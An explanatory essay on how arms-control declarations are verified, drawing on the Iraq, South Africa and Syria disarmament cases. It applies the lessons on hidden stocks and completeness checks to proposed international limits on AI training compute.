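# Declared and hidden stocks: how arms-control inventories are verified, and what that implies for agreements on AI training compute

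## What can a declaration of disarmament leave out?

Arms-control verification means checking whether a state or an armed group has done what it promised to do with its weapons. It usually starts from the party's own declaration of what it holds, where it keeps it and what it has already destroyed. Inspectors can visit the listed sites and count what is there, but they cannot tell from the count alone whether the list is complete. This problem is old in nuclear and chemical arms control, and researchers have met it again in proposals to limit the computation used to train AI models.

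### A depot with 1,100 shells

In a hypothetical case, a treaty requires an army to give up all 1,100 artillery shells in its depot. The army declares 1,000 and moves the other 100 to a barn forty kilometres away. Inspectors count the 1,000 shells, match the serial numbers to the list, open a few to see that they are real, and watch a contractor destroy them all. Every check passes, although the army still has 100 shells.

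The army's list was a baseline declaration, the first full declaration under an agreement, against which inspectors check later changes. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study of how nuclear-armed states might make such lists, uses the term in much the same way.) The list was correct, because the 1,000 shells it declared existed and were where the army said. But it was not complete, because it left out the 100 shells in the barn, which the army should have declared. Those 100 shells are a residual stock, meaning limited or banned items that a party still holds after it says it has given them up.

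The inspectors could open all 1,000 shells at the depot and still find none of the 100 in the barn. To find those, they need other kinds of evidence, such as factory records, satellite photographs or information from a storekeeper.

Nuclear inspectors also use the terms correctness and completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA (2013) holds that its most common type of agreement gives it both the right and the obligation to verify correctness and completeness, so that it can give credible assurance that nobody has diverted declared material and that no undeclared activity exists. According to its glossary of inspection terms (IAEA, 2022), the agency concentrated on material at declared facilities until undeclared material was discovered at undeclared places in states that already had such agreements.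 In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen its checks on completeness. Its authority to make those checks still faces occasional legal challenges.

A declaration can also leave things out without anyone cheating, because it only has to cover what the agreement asks for. The IAEA counts material as undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it. If the treaty had covered only that one depot, the army's list would have been complete without the shells in the barn. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that reluctant states might start by declaring a single category, such as deployed warheads, or just their total stocks of warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The United States, France and the United Kingdom have announced the sizes of their arsenals voluntarily, outside any formal agreement and without verification.

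### Unaccounted for is not the same as hidden

Suppose the inspectors now find the factory's delivery book, which records 1,100 shells sent to the depot. They can draw up a material balance, which compares what a party made or acquired with what it used, destroyed and still holds. Here 1,100 shells arrived and 1,000 went to the contractor, so 100 are unaccounted for, meaning that the records and evidence do not show what happened to them.

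Shells hidden in a barn would explain the gap in the army's records, but other explanations are possible. The army may have fired 100 shells in a training exercise without recording it, or lost them in a truck fire. A factory clerk may have recorded an order that never left the yard, or a nervous officer may have blown up the shells one night without a witness. In these other cases, the army doesn't have the missing shells, but the gap remains.

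A balance that closes also shows very little if the declared total is false. If the army had burned the delivery book and written a new one showing 1,000, the balance would have closed at zero with 100 shells still in the barn. The UN Special Commission, which inspected Iraq in the 1990s, gave a similar warning in a report sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Its balances accounted for the totals Iraq had declared, but it had not verified all of those totals.

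Gaps in nuclear accounts can also come from measurement error. Plants handle uranium and plutonium as powders and liquids, and every weighing is slightly off, so the books seldom balance exactly even when everyone is honest. The IAEA therefore tests whether measurement uncertainty could explain a gap before treating it as evidence of anything else.

Whether a hidden stock exists is a separate question from whether anyone can show that it does not. An army that fired its last 100 shells and kept no log may never be able to prove that it has none left. Hans Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, kept to this distinction under a good deal of pressure. As head of the UN inspectors, he reported that some 1,000 tonnes of Iraqi chemical agent were unaccounted for and said that "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but added that he could not exclude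 the possibility either.

### Two ways to be wrong

Somebody still has to decide whether to accept the declaration, usually before all the evidence is in. They could wrongly accept the list of 1,000 shells from the army with the barn, or wrongly reject an equally long list from a neighbouring army that really had 1,000 shells but keeps untidy books. In its statistics for nuclear material, the IAEA calls the corresponding errors non-detection and false alarm.

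If a false declaration is accepted, the other parties may disarm in return, lift sanctions or end inspections, while the cheating country keeps weapons they believe are gone. It may also have a head start on breakout, a rapid return to the banned capability. If a true declaration is rejected, a country that has complied stays under sanctions or is attacked for weapons it does not have. Over time, a government that expects to be disbelieved whatever it hands over also has less reason to hand over anything. According to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), the inspectors who worked in Iraq up to the eve of the 2003 war had found no evidence of revived weapons programmes or significant quantities of banned items, though long lists of items were still unaccounted for.

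With a fixed amount of evidence, inspectors can miss fewer cheats only by accusing more honest armies. Suppose that out of 100 armies, 10 are hiding shells and 90 are honest but keep careless records. Inspectors who reject every declaration with a gap in the records might catch 9 of the 10 cheats but also condemn 9 of the 90 honest armies, so half of their accusations would be false. If they act only on large gaps, they will accuse fewer honest armies but miss more cheats. They need more or better evidence to reduce both errors.

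When the IAEA checks declared nuclear material, it generally sets the probability of a false alarm low, at 1% for example, partly because each alarm means an investigation. It usually plans how many items to test by aiming for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, so even at the highest level it accepts about one miss in ten. These figures apply only to material on the list. Inspectors can't calculate a matching figure this way for an undeclared barn, because they have no list of its contents to sample from. The IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is not possible and says it aims for credible assurance.

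Much then depends on who has to prove what. In 1998 Iraq argued that unless the inspectors could show it had kept banned items, they must certify that it had complied. The Commission replied, in the report that Türk and van Walsum passed on, that this reversed the duties the Security Council had set and would make serious error likely, because the state controls access to the most basic information. That argument is strong where the state is withholding records, but weaker where the records are truly gone, since even a willing state cannot then produce them. Blix allowed that Iraq might not find it easy to supply the evidence in every case, but still held that finding it was not the inspectors' job. A party that means to disarm honestly therefore has a practical reason to keep records, because a log that takes little effort to write on the day may be impossible to replace ten years later.

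### Disclosure, verification, supervised destruction

The Security Council's resolutions on Iraq set out three steps, none of which can replace another, in an order that would suit almost any disarmament. First the state discloses everything it has, then inspectors verify the disclosure, and finally the weapons, materials and facilities are destroyed, removed or made harmless under international supervision.

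Without disclosure, inspectors can still search, but if they find thirty shells in a shed, they cannot tell whether those are the whole stock or a small part of it. They also cannot draw up a material balance. The Commission declined to present one for Iraq's biological weapons because, as the report in Türk and van Walsum explains, neither side of the balance had a firm basis. Even a dishonest disclosure is useful, because it commits a government to figures that a document or laboratory sample may later contradict.

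Destruction can still be real without verification. The contractor crushes 1,000 shells, so there are 1,000 fewer in the world, but the destruction log records only what the army chose to bring. The Commission learned this after generally basing its early favourable conclusions on Iraq's declarations taken at face value. It had to revise those conclusions when a large cache of documents turned up in 1995.

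If an army destroys its shells with no inspector present, it may be impossible to tell from the craters and scrap whether it destroyed 1,100 or 1,000. This hurts an honest army most, because it has destroyed the evidence that would support its declaration. Inspectors then have to do forensic work, which the Commission complained it was never meant to do.

A failure at one step carries over into the next. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter from Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, records the complaint that Iraq's refusal to supply the information needed for verification made the next step "impossible". Even completing every step is not enough. The inspectors at the invented depot received a disclosure, checked it and supervised the destruction, but they missed the barn because they checked only whether the disclosure was correct, not whether it was complete. After 2013, there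 was similar doubt about whether Syria had declared all its chemical weapons.

### Why AI chips come into it

Training a large AI model means adjusting its internal numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. AI training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP and consider agreements that would forbid training runs above a set limit.

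Arithmetic on that scale requires large numbers of AI chips, processors that carry out very many such operations at once. A data centre is the building that houses the chips and supplies their power and cooling. The number of chips, their speed and the time available together limit what a developer can train. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second (an invented but plausible figure), 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A hidden tenth of that stock, 1,000 chips, would need about 290 days.

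Chips differ in speed, so a simple count can mislead, as a count of guns would if it lumped pistols with howitzers. Measuring in H100-equivalents avoids this by converting any mix of chips into the number of H100s with the same total computing power. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and a chip three times as powerful counts as three H100-equivalents.

The main reason to verify chips is that everything else is hard to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges that current techniques cannot reliably check a model's inner workings on another party's behalf, and notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects kept in large, noticeable buildings, and their capacity can be measured. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, so it might have records like the delivery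 book in the depot story.

The terms "incorrect" and "incomplete" apply fairly well to declarations about AI training compute. A declaration is incorrect if a developer lists its data centre but misstates what it trains there, and incomplete if it leaves the data centre out. Wasil and colleagues want to detect unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They ask for warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and for methods that are very likely to reveal a violation.

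AI chips differ from weapons in other ways. Under a total ban, any nerve-gas shell is a violation, but AI chips are commercial products with many lawful uses, so an inspector who finds a thousand of them learns little until she knows who owns them, whether they were declared and what they are computing. Uranium is a closer comparison, because power stations use it lawfully and inspectors check that it stays there. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, and so use chips it never owned or imported. This form of evasion has no obvious parallel with weapons.

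Age also affects chemical weapons and chips differently. Mustard agent from shells recovered in Iraq was still 94 to 97% pure after seven years. A seven-year-old chip that still runs works as well as it did when new, but newer chips far outperform it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the computation used in frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that pace, a hidden stock that can match today's largest training run could manage a quarter of the largest run in one year and a sixteenth in two years.

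Hidden chips become less of a concern over time only while the growth continues. An agreement on training compute would exist to slow or stop that growth, and the better it held everyone else back, the longer a hidden stock would keep its value. If the limit is a fixed number of FLOP, enough old chips running for long enough can exceed it, just as new ones can. Wasil and colleagues list the use of older chips among the ways to evade customs monitoring.

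## What happens when weapons are destroyed with no inspector present?

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly blew up, melted and buried a large part of its banned weapons. UN inspectors spent the next seven years trying to work out how much it had destroyed, and still had many open questions when they left in 1998. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons at about the same time, also with no inspector present, yet the IAEA was largely satisfied within two years of the country's first declaration. As far as anyone has established since, both governments had given up their weapons, but they left very different evidence and treated inspectors very differently.

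### What Iraq declared and what it kept

Resolution 687, which the Security Council adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the declaration and supervise the destruction, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq's presidency had just collected reports from the armed forces on which weapons had survived the war, so the government knew fairly well what it held. According to the Commission's 1999 report, which Türk and van Walsum forwarded to the Security Council, a high-level committee then decided to hand over only part of the stock, mostly the least modern weapons, and to keep the rest, along with the equipment and know-how to restart production.

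According to an inspectors' account posted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85 undeclared, nearly two-thirds of its force. It declared 30 special warheads, which were built to carry chemical or biological agents, and kept 45 undeclared. It declared no biological weapons, and until July 1995 it denied ever having had a programme to make them.

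The plan to keep all this lasted only a few months. In June 1991 IAEA inspectors at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, photographed nuclear weapons equipment that Iraq had hidden. Later that month the committee decided to destroy some of the hidden weapons itself, in a way that meant nobody could later establish exactly what had been destroyed or how much. Iraq admitted this only in March 1992, after the Commission had indicated that it had evidence that Iraq had kept weapons. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records that the admission covered the 85 missiles, more than 130 warheads and 8 launchers.

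In a November 1997 letter, Iraq told the Security Council that it had kept no written or visual records, because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". This can't have been quite true, because two years earlier Iraq had given the Commission an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed.

Some items were also diverted on their way to destruction, and Iraq did not declare this. A major in the Special Republican Guard told the Commission that he had received diverted missile production equipment and components in July 1991 and, on orders, hidden them at a private villa until March 1992.

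### Digging up the missiles

The inspectors had most success with imported missiles, because there were records outside Iraq. As far as the Commission could tell, all 819 came from a single supplier, which provided delivery data and engine serial numbers. Iraq said that it had used 8 before 1980, 516 in the war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War. The Commission had watched another 48 being destroyed. That left the 85 that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret.

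In 1996 and 1997 the inspectors excavated the demolition sites, sent remnants to laboratories and identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. The Commission's members then said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were "effectively accounted for". Inspectors can therefore verify secret destruction years later if the fragments are still recognisable and an outside record shows how many weapons there should be.

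Inspectors had neither advantage with weapons that Iraq had made itself. The inventory that listed the 85 imported missiles also listed seven home-made ones, and inspectors found no trace of those. When a first dig for home-made engine parts turned up far fewer than the documents listed, Iraq said it had already dug up most of the missing ones in 1992 and melted them in foundries. The inspectors asked for the metal and received 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes. Only 24 of the ingots showed signs of engine parts, and the foundries had been melting other things at the same time. Iraq then said it had thrown the remaining parts, about two tonnes, into rivers. In July 1998 a team recovered 300 to 400 kilograms.

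By this stage the Commission had given up counting components and was comparing total weights, which cannot be used to distinguish a turbo pump from scrap. When that failed too, it asked outside experts what Iraq could have built. They judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines but still had production problems. This was useful but did not show where the parts had gone.

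The excavations also let inspectors check Iraq's account of what the weapons had contained and when it had destroyed them. Inspectors recovered remnants of between 43 and 45 of the 45 secretly destroyed special warheads. But laboratories found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on some of the remnants, and Iraq had always denied putting VX into weapons. Iraq also said it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, and produced a document to support this. But an aerial photograph taken that day showed neither warheads nor destruction at the declared spot, according to the account from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

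For six years Iraq claimed that it had destroyed some of its missile launchers in July 1991, and it coached its witnesses to say the same. It changed the date to October only after the inspectors had checked their photographs. Iraq had therefore kept the launchers for three months longer than it first claimed. It had also planted unrelated parts at warhead destruction sites to make inspectors believe they had found everything. This worked in 1992, when the Commission judged the physical evidence to be partly consistent with Iraq's account.

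### Melted rockets and missing shells

The chemical stockpile was far larger, and foreign suppliers answered only some of the Commission's questions about it. Iraq declared that in January 1991 it had held 127,941 "special munitions", meaning bombs, shells, rockets and warheads made or bought for chemical or biological use. Many were empty. The Commission's confidence depended heavily on Iraq's account of what had happened to each group.

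| Iraq's account | Declared | Of these, filled | What the Commission established | Its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived the war | 56,281 | 22,263 | 40,048 destroyed under supervision, nearly all the rest otherwise accounted for | High |
| Destroyed in the 1991 war | 41,998 | 5,498 | About 34,000 accepted as destroyed; 2,000 empty ones uncertain; 550 filled ones unaccounted for | "A certain degree" |
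| Destroyed secretly by Iraq | 29,662 | 854 | About 13,660 accepted as destroyed; 15,900 empty ones and about 100 filled ones not accounted for | Lesser |

Inspectors could accept that Iraq had destroyed weapons without being able to count them. The 13,660 include about 11,500 rockets that Iraq had blown up. Inspectors saw the wreckage, but it was too badly damaged to count. The figures for the war losses don't add up to the declared total, because bombing had wrecked the depots too thoroughly for an accurate count.

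The 15,900 consisted of 15,000 empty rockets and about 900 empty bombs, all of which Iraq said it had melted. Iraq again offered ingots for most of them, and the Commission again found the metal inadequate as proof. Iraq offered nothing for 308 of the bombs. Better inspection could not have settled the number, because an ingot looks much the same whether 5,000 rockets were melted or 15,000. Iraq would have had to fill the casings before they could harm anyone. Fewer than 3% of the 29,662 munitions in the headline figure contained any agent, though the figure is easy to misread as a missing chemical arsenal.

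The 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent were a more serious matter. Iraq said it had "lost" them shortly after the war, and argued that nobody needed to account for them because the agent would have decayed long ago. In 1997 and 1998, inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site. The agent, sampled in April 1998, was still 94 to 97% pure, so any surviving shells from the missing 550 would probably still be usable. This refuted Iraq's argument, but it was not evidence that the 550 still existed.

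The 550 missing shells also seem less significant given the errors the Commission accepted elsewhere. Iraq declared that 13,000 other mustard shells had survived the war, and the inspectors counted 12,792, which was 208 short. The Commission attributed discrepancies of several hundred in this part of the stockpile to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons. It had some reason to treat the 550 more strictly, since Iraq itself had named them as a separate missing batch. Still, an army that had handled more than 200,000 such munitions in a decade might well have lost that many.

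In July 1998 an inspection team at Iraq's air force headquarters found a record of the chemical munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s, which put the Commission's whole calculation in doubt. Iraqi officials took the record from the chief inspector and never gave it back, but the team had seen that it showed about 6,000 fewer aerial bombs used than Iraq had declared. The Commission's accounts started from what Iraq said it had left in 1991, after subtracting what it had used in the war with Iran. If Iraq had used 6,000 fewer bombs, it should have had 6,000 more in 1991 than the accounts allowed for. For comparison, the declared stock of mustard-filled bombs left after the Gulf War was 2,669.

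The air force record might have been incomplete, or Iraq might have guessed at the wartime use it declared. Iraq's other records from those years were poor. By calculation, 5,650 tonnes of the chemicals it used to make its agents should have been left over, but it declared only 3,915. Iraq blamed missing delivery records, leaks and bad storage. But by taking back the air force record, it made the innocent explanations for the bombs much harder to check.

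### A million pages from a chicken farm

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamal, who had run much of Iraq's weapons industry, defected in August 1995. Soon afterwards, Iraqi officials led inspectors to a chicken farm where 150 crates held more than a million pages of documents. The officials blamed Kamal for most or all of the concealment. Within weeks, Iraq admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons and deployed them for combat, which it had still denied in July.

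One of the documents described how a nuclear weapons site had carried out the concealment orders of April 1991. The staff were to remove evidence, move papers to hiding places, alter buildings, invent cover stories and hold mock inspections. After reading such papers, the Commission began asking for physical or documentary proof of each claim about the 1991 destruction, which led to the excavations of 1996 and 1997.

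The documents did little for Iraq's credibility because they had obvious gaps. Aerial photographs showed that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the inspectors arrived. The crates held nothing from the Ministry of Defence and only about 200 documents on the biological programme. The Commission concluded that somebody had sorted the papers beforehand. After this, it gave little weight to statements that a record no longer existed, especially since inspectors had several times found papers that Iraq had called lost.

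The episode also affected how Iraq behaved. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) reports that American investigators in Iraq later concluded that the 1995 papers had destroyed international confidence in anything Iraq declared afterwards, and that Iraq had learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions. A government that lied in its first declaration must therefore choose between correcting the record, which proves that it lied, and leaving the gaps in place.

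### Who has to prove it?

Against this background, Iraq demanded in August 1998 that the Commission either prove its suspicions or certify that Iraq had disarmed. According to Türk and van Walsum, the Commission answered by pointing to the duties that the Security Council had set. It also said it was convinced that Iraq still held records of production, use and destruction, and that these offered the best hope of closing the gaps.

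Iraq also had a reasonable complaint, even if it was badly placed to make it. In June 1998 the Commission drew up a list of priority issues, but it warned that settling all of them would still not amount to a full accounting. If the priority issues remained unsettled, the lesser ones would become more important. An Iraqi official who really had no weapons left could fairly ask what he would have to produce and how he would know when he had finished.

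The question of who should bear the consequences of missing evidence became confused with the question of what that gap implies about whether the weapons still exist. The Commission had a strong case on the first question. Iraq had broken the rules by destroying the weapons in secret, and giving it the benefit of the doubt would have given every later violator a reason to destroy its records. But a rule about the burden of proof cannot settle the second question. The Council could properly keep sanctions on Iraq for failing to prove its case, but that failure did not entitle anyone to conclude that Iraq was armed.

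After UNSCOM withdrew, inspectors did not return until November 2002, under its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix. Iraq told its military leaders to cooperate completely. But by then the invasion was only about four months away, and access to buildings could not recover records of what had happened at demolition sites in 1991.

### What the search after the invasion found

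The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led task force that searched the country after the invasion, published its main report in autumn 2004. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war and that they "do not exist". According to Arms Control Today, the group found that Iraq had eliminated its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had apparently eliminated its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud missiles, the imported type that UNSCOM had tried hard to count, or that it had sent banned weapons abroad.

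In each of these categories, Iraq turned out not to have retained what was "unaccounted for". But inspectors had correctly inferred hidden programmes from gaps before. At the end of 1991 the Commission concluded that Iraq had not declared all its missiles, and Iraq admitted this three months later. In April 1995 the Commission reported that Iraq had imported more bacterial growth medium than it could explain by civilian use, and that there was a high risk the medium had been used for biological weapons. Iraq admitted to the biological weapons programme on 1 July.

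The inspectors' successful inferences were about what Iraq had made or acquired, and they were based on positive evidence, such as import figures with no plausible civilian explanation. The claim that failed in 2003 was about what Iraq still had, and it depended on assuming that weapons not proven destroyed still existed. That assumption is unreliable when a government destroys weapons without keeping records. Even in late 1991, when the Commission was right that Iraq's declaration was false, Iraq had probably already destroyed most of the missiles it had left out.

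A gap in the accounts is weak evidence of hidden rockets when destroying them without records would probably leave a gap too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gap would appear 95% of the time if Iraq had hidden its rockets and 90% of the time if it had melted them without records. An inspector who initially thought both equally likely should, on finding a gap, raise her estimate of the chance of hidden rockets only from 50% to about 51%.

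Iraq's lies were better evidence than the gaps and understandably persuaded people, but a government may also lie about weapons it no longer has, for example to conceal how far its scientists had got. According to the inspectors' account at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, this was part of the reason Iraq carried out the destruction the way it did. Suspicious movements could also have ordinary explanations. The Survey Group found that Iraq often moved conventional arms to protect them from attack, and that American intelligence often mistook them for banned weapons.

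However, Duelfer acknowledged occasional finds of chemical munitions made before 1991. Strictly speaking, these are a residual stock, since Iraq had said they were all gone. But scattered old shells are weak evidence that a government decided to keep an arsenal. UNSCOM had recovered its dozen mustard shells in much the same way. Whether anyone meant to keep such weapons matters a good deal to a government deciding whether to go to war.

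Because of looting, the insurgency and reluctant witnesses, the Survey Group could in most ways gather less information than the UN inspectors had. It also found that Saddam Hussein meant to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, and that Iraq could have made mustard agent within months. The inspectors' doubts about Iraq's intentions were therefore better founded than the claims about its stocks.

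### South Africa's seven cores

South Africa built six nuclear devices and had made the core of a seventh when its government stopped production in November 1989. Each used highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The president ordered the devices dismantled in February 1990. By 6 September 1991 the state arms company, Armscor, had removed and melted all the cores and returned the metal to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. Ten days later South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force, and in October the country submitted its first inventory.

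The inventory listed nuclear material and the places that held it, but not bombs, because South Africa had no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to disclose a past weapons programme. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports a first attempt to judge whether the inventory was complete, made while the programme was still secret. The team asked to see the Vastrap site in the Kalahari desert, where it found a metal shed with a concrete floor and reported no evidence of a nuclear test.

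On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced the former programme to parliament. It then emerged that Vastrap had two shafts, dug in the 1970s for nuclear tests that never took place. The team's statement and its finding on the uranium inventory had both been accurate, but the 1992 report had missed an entire weapons programme, because a complete list of uranium can omit what the uranium was once used for.

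South Africa also destroyed records. On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered documents on the weapons programme destroyed, and the work was finished on 23 March, the day before his speech. There were no records of how Armscor had taken apart the first device, built for demonstration, or of how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the programme. In these respects, South Africa's case looks uncomfortably like Iraq's.

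The big difference was that the uranium had survived. Unlike a rocket, weapons uranium is still usable after it has been melted down, and inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how a team audited the records of transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. The team also matched identification numbers on surviving parts to the log books for each device.

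The harder question was whether South Africa had made more enriched uranium than it declared. Its pilot enrichment plant split natural uranium into a small stream rich in uranium-235 and a large depleted stream. The uranium-235 in the two streams should add up to the amount fed in, the same kind of material balance that UNSCOM attempted for missiles. In 1992 the amounts did not match. The plant's managers had carefully measured the enriched stream but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted one, which they thought nearly worthless.

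The team could investigate this discrepancy because the operating records had survived. The inspection agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. They covered what went in and out of the plant, when each section was running, and electricity consumption from 1980 on. For instance, the records matched a halt in production of almost two years that began in August 1979 because of technical problems. The team examined thousands of these records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. By September 1993 the discrepancy had shrunk to within normal uncertainty. The IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared.

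Access also made a difference. Inspectors carried out more than 150 inspections in under two years, and South Africa let them into every place they asked to see, including places it had not listed. In July 1993 they watched workers fill the Vastrap shafts with sand and reinforced concrete. The IAEA also had a standing invitation to return, so it could follow up new information without negotiating for entry.

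One discrepancy remained at a second, larger plant, which made low-enriched fuel for a power station. The uranium-235 accounts did not balance there either, and the IAEA had given the problem lower priority. In a later statement, the IAEA treated the highly enriched uranium as settled and described work on the low-enriched uranium as continuing. According to South African History Online, the agency confirmed in August 1994 that it had verified the dismantling of the six devices and the unfinished seventh.

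I think the difference in treatment is mostly justifiable, though an Iraqi official might have called it a double standard, since the IAEA reached a favourable finding with a balance still open and UNSCOM would not do the same.

The unresolved balance concerned material that can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Inspectors had generally confirmed South Africa's account when they checked it, while Iraq had repeatedly changed its own. But no occupying army ever searched South Africa, so the favourable finding there has never been tested as the gaps in Iraq's account were.

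The inspectors added to the loss of evidence by advising South Africa to destroy any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal the design of the devices. They also advised it to keep the archive for three more months in case of further questions, then destroy it. These papers could help prove what South Africa had dismantled, but they could also have helped someone else build the same devices.

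## Can supervised destruction still leave a hidden stock?

Iraq and South Africa destroyed weapons without outside inspectors present. Syria, as arms-control treaties intend, declared a stock of chemical weapons in 2013, handed it over and let inspectors confirm that it was gone. In May 2026, twelve years after the declared chemicals left the country, inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared.

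### What Syria gave up in 2014

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an opposition-held area on the outskirts of Damascus. They killed an estimated 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility, but the United States was threatening airstrikes, and within a month Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, could now send inspectors.

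Syria said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026) and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Because of the civil war, most of them had to be destroyed abroad. The OPCW and the United Nations ran the mission jointly, and more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into its fund, according to Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time. Kimball (2026), in *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, puts the amount removed and disposed of at 1,308 tonnes.

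The OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 1,308 tonnes of declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014 have been destroyed, along with all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Assad's forces could no longer use those chemicals, whatever else they kept.

But as with the shells in the barn, a government hiding two tonnes could have delivered the same 1,308 tonnes as one hiding nothing. Inspectors needed evidence from outside the declared stock to tell them apart.

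### Twenty-six questions

The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team started looking for such evidence in 2014. It compared Syria's declaration with laboratory results from samples and with what Syrian officials said in meetings. If a sample contained traces that the declaration did not account for, Syria had to explain them, and the team checked whether the explanation fitted the chemistry.

The OPCW's consultations with Syria moved very slowly. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist* reports that in late 2023 the two sides had just held their twenty-fifth round, after a gap of more than two and a half years. The OPCW's team had taken samples at two sites during a limited visit, and Syria had sent a diplomatic note explaining the results, which the OPCW was still translating and analysing.

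Syria amended its declaration several times. Each amendment made the list more complete but showed that the previous version had been wrong. When a government amends its declaration under questioning, it can limit the changes to what inspectors have already detected, so the declaration may grow for years and still omit much of what the government knows.

By May 2026 the OPCW had raised 26 issues about the declaration (unrelated to the 26 declared locations) and resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of "potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions. The OPCW could not account for these items, but it had not established that they existed.

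The sarin attacks of 2017 were much stronger evidence. Investigators found that Syrian jets dropped sarin on Ltamenah in March and that sarin hit Khan Shaykhun in April. Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin ingredients three years earlier, so its forces must have kept some back or made or bought more. The 2018 chlorine attack on Douma is weaker evidence about the declaration, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that the convention treats as a weapon only when someone intends to use it as one.

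In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organisation, including its vote.

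Russia, Assad's ally, told the Security Council in the 2023 debate that Syria had fully met its obligations. The OPCW still assessed that Syria's declaration was not accurate and complete, but it could not say how much was missing or where it was. Inspectors need much less information to detect that a declaration is false than to find what it left out.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new one under Ahmad al-Sharaa promised to cooperate. The first two inspection teams arrived in March and April 2025. They visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus, including facilities of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which outsiders had long believed to be central to the programme, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In June 2025 a new Office of Special Missions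 at the OPCW took over the assessment team's work.

In January 2026 Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March three more boxes with over 7,500 pages. By June the total had passed 60,000 pages, as Flatoff reports, citing Syria's UN ambassador. In October the foreign minister spoke of more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. These counts are a better measure of cooperation than of how much has been learned, since someone still has to translate the papers and compare them with the declaration.

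The OPCW also had information that more than 100 further locations "may have been involved" in chemical weapons activities. They include military bases, laboratories and administrative buildings, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. An office where someone once signed orders for chemicals may hold nothing today, so some news reports go too far in calling these locations 100 undeclared sites. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of them and judged that at least four could be places Syria should have declared. Inspectors choose where to go by priority and safety, so this proportion can't be applied to the whole list.

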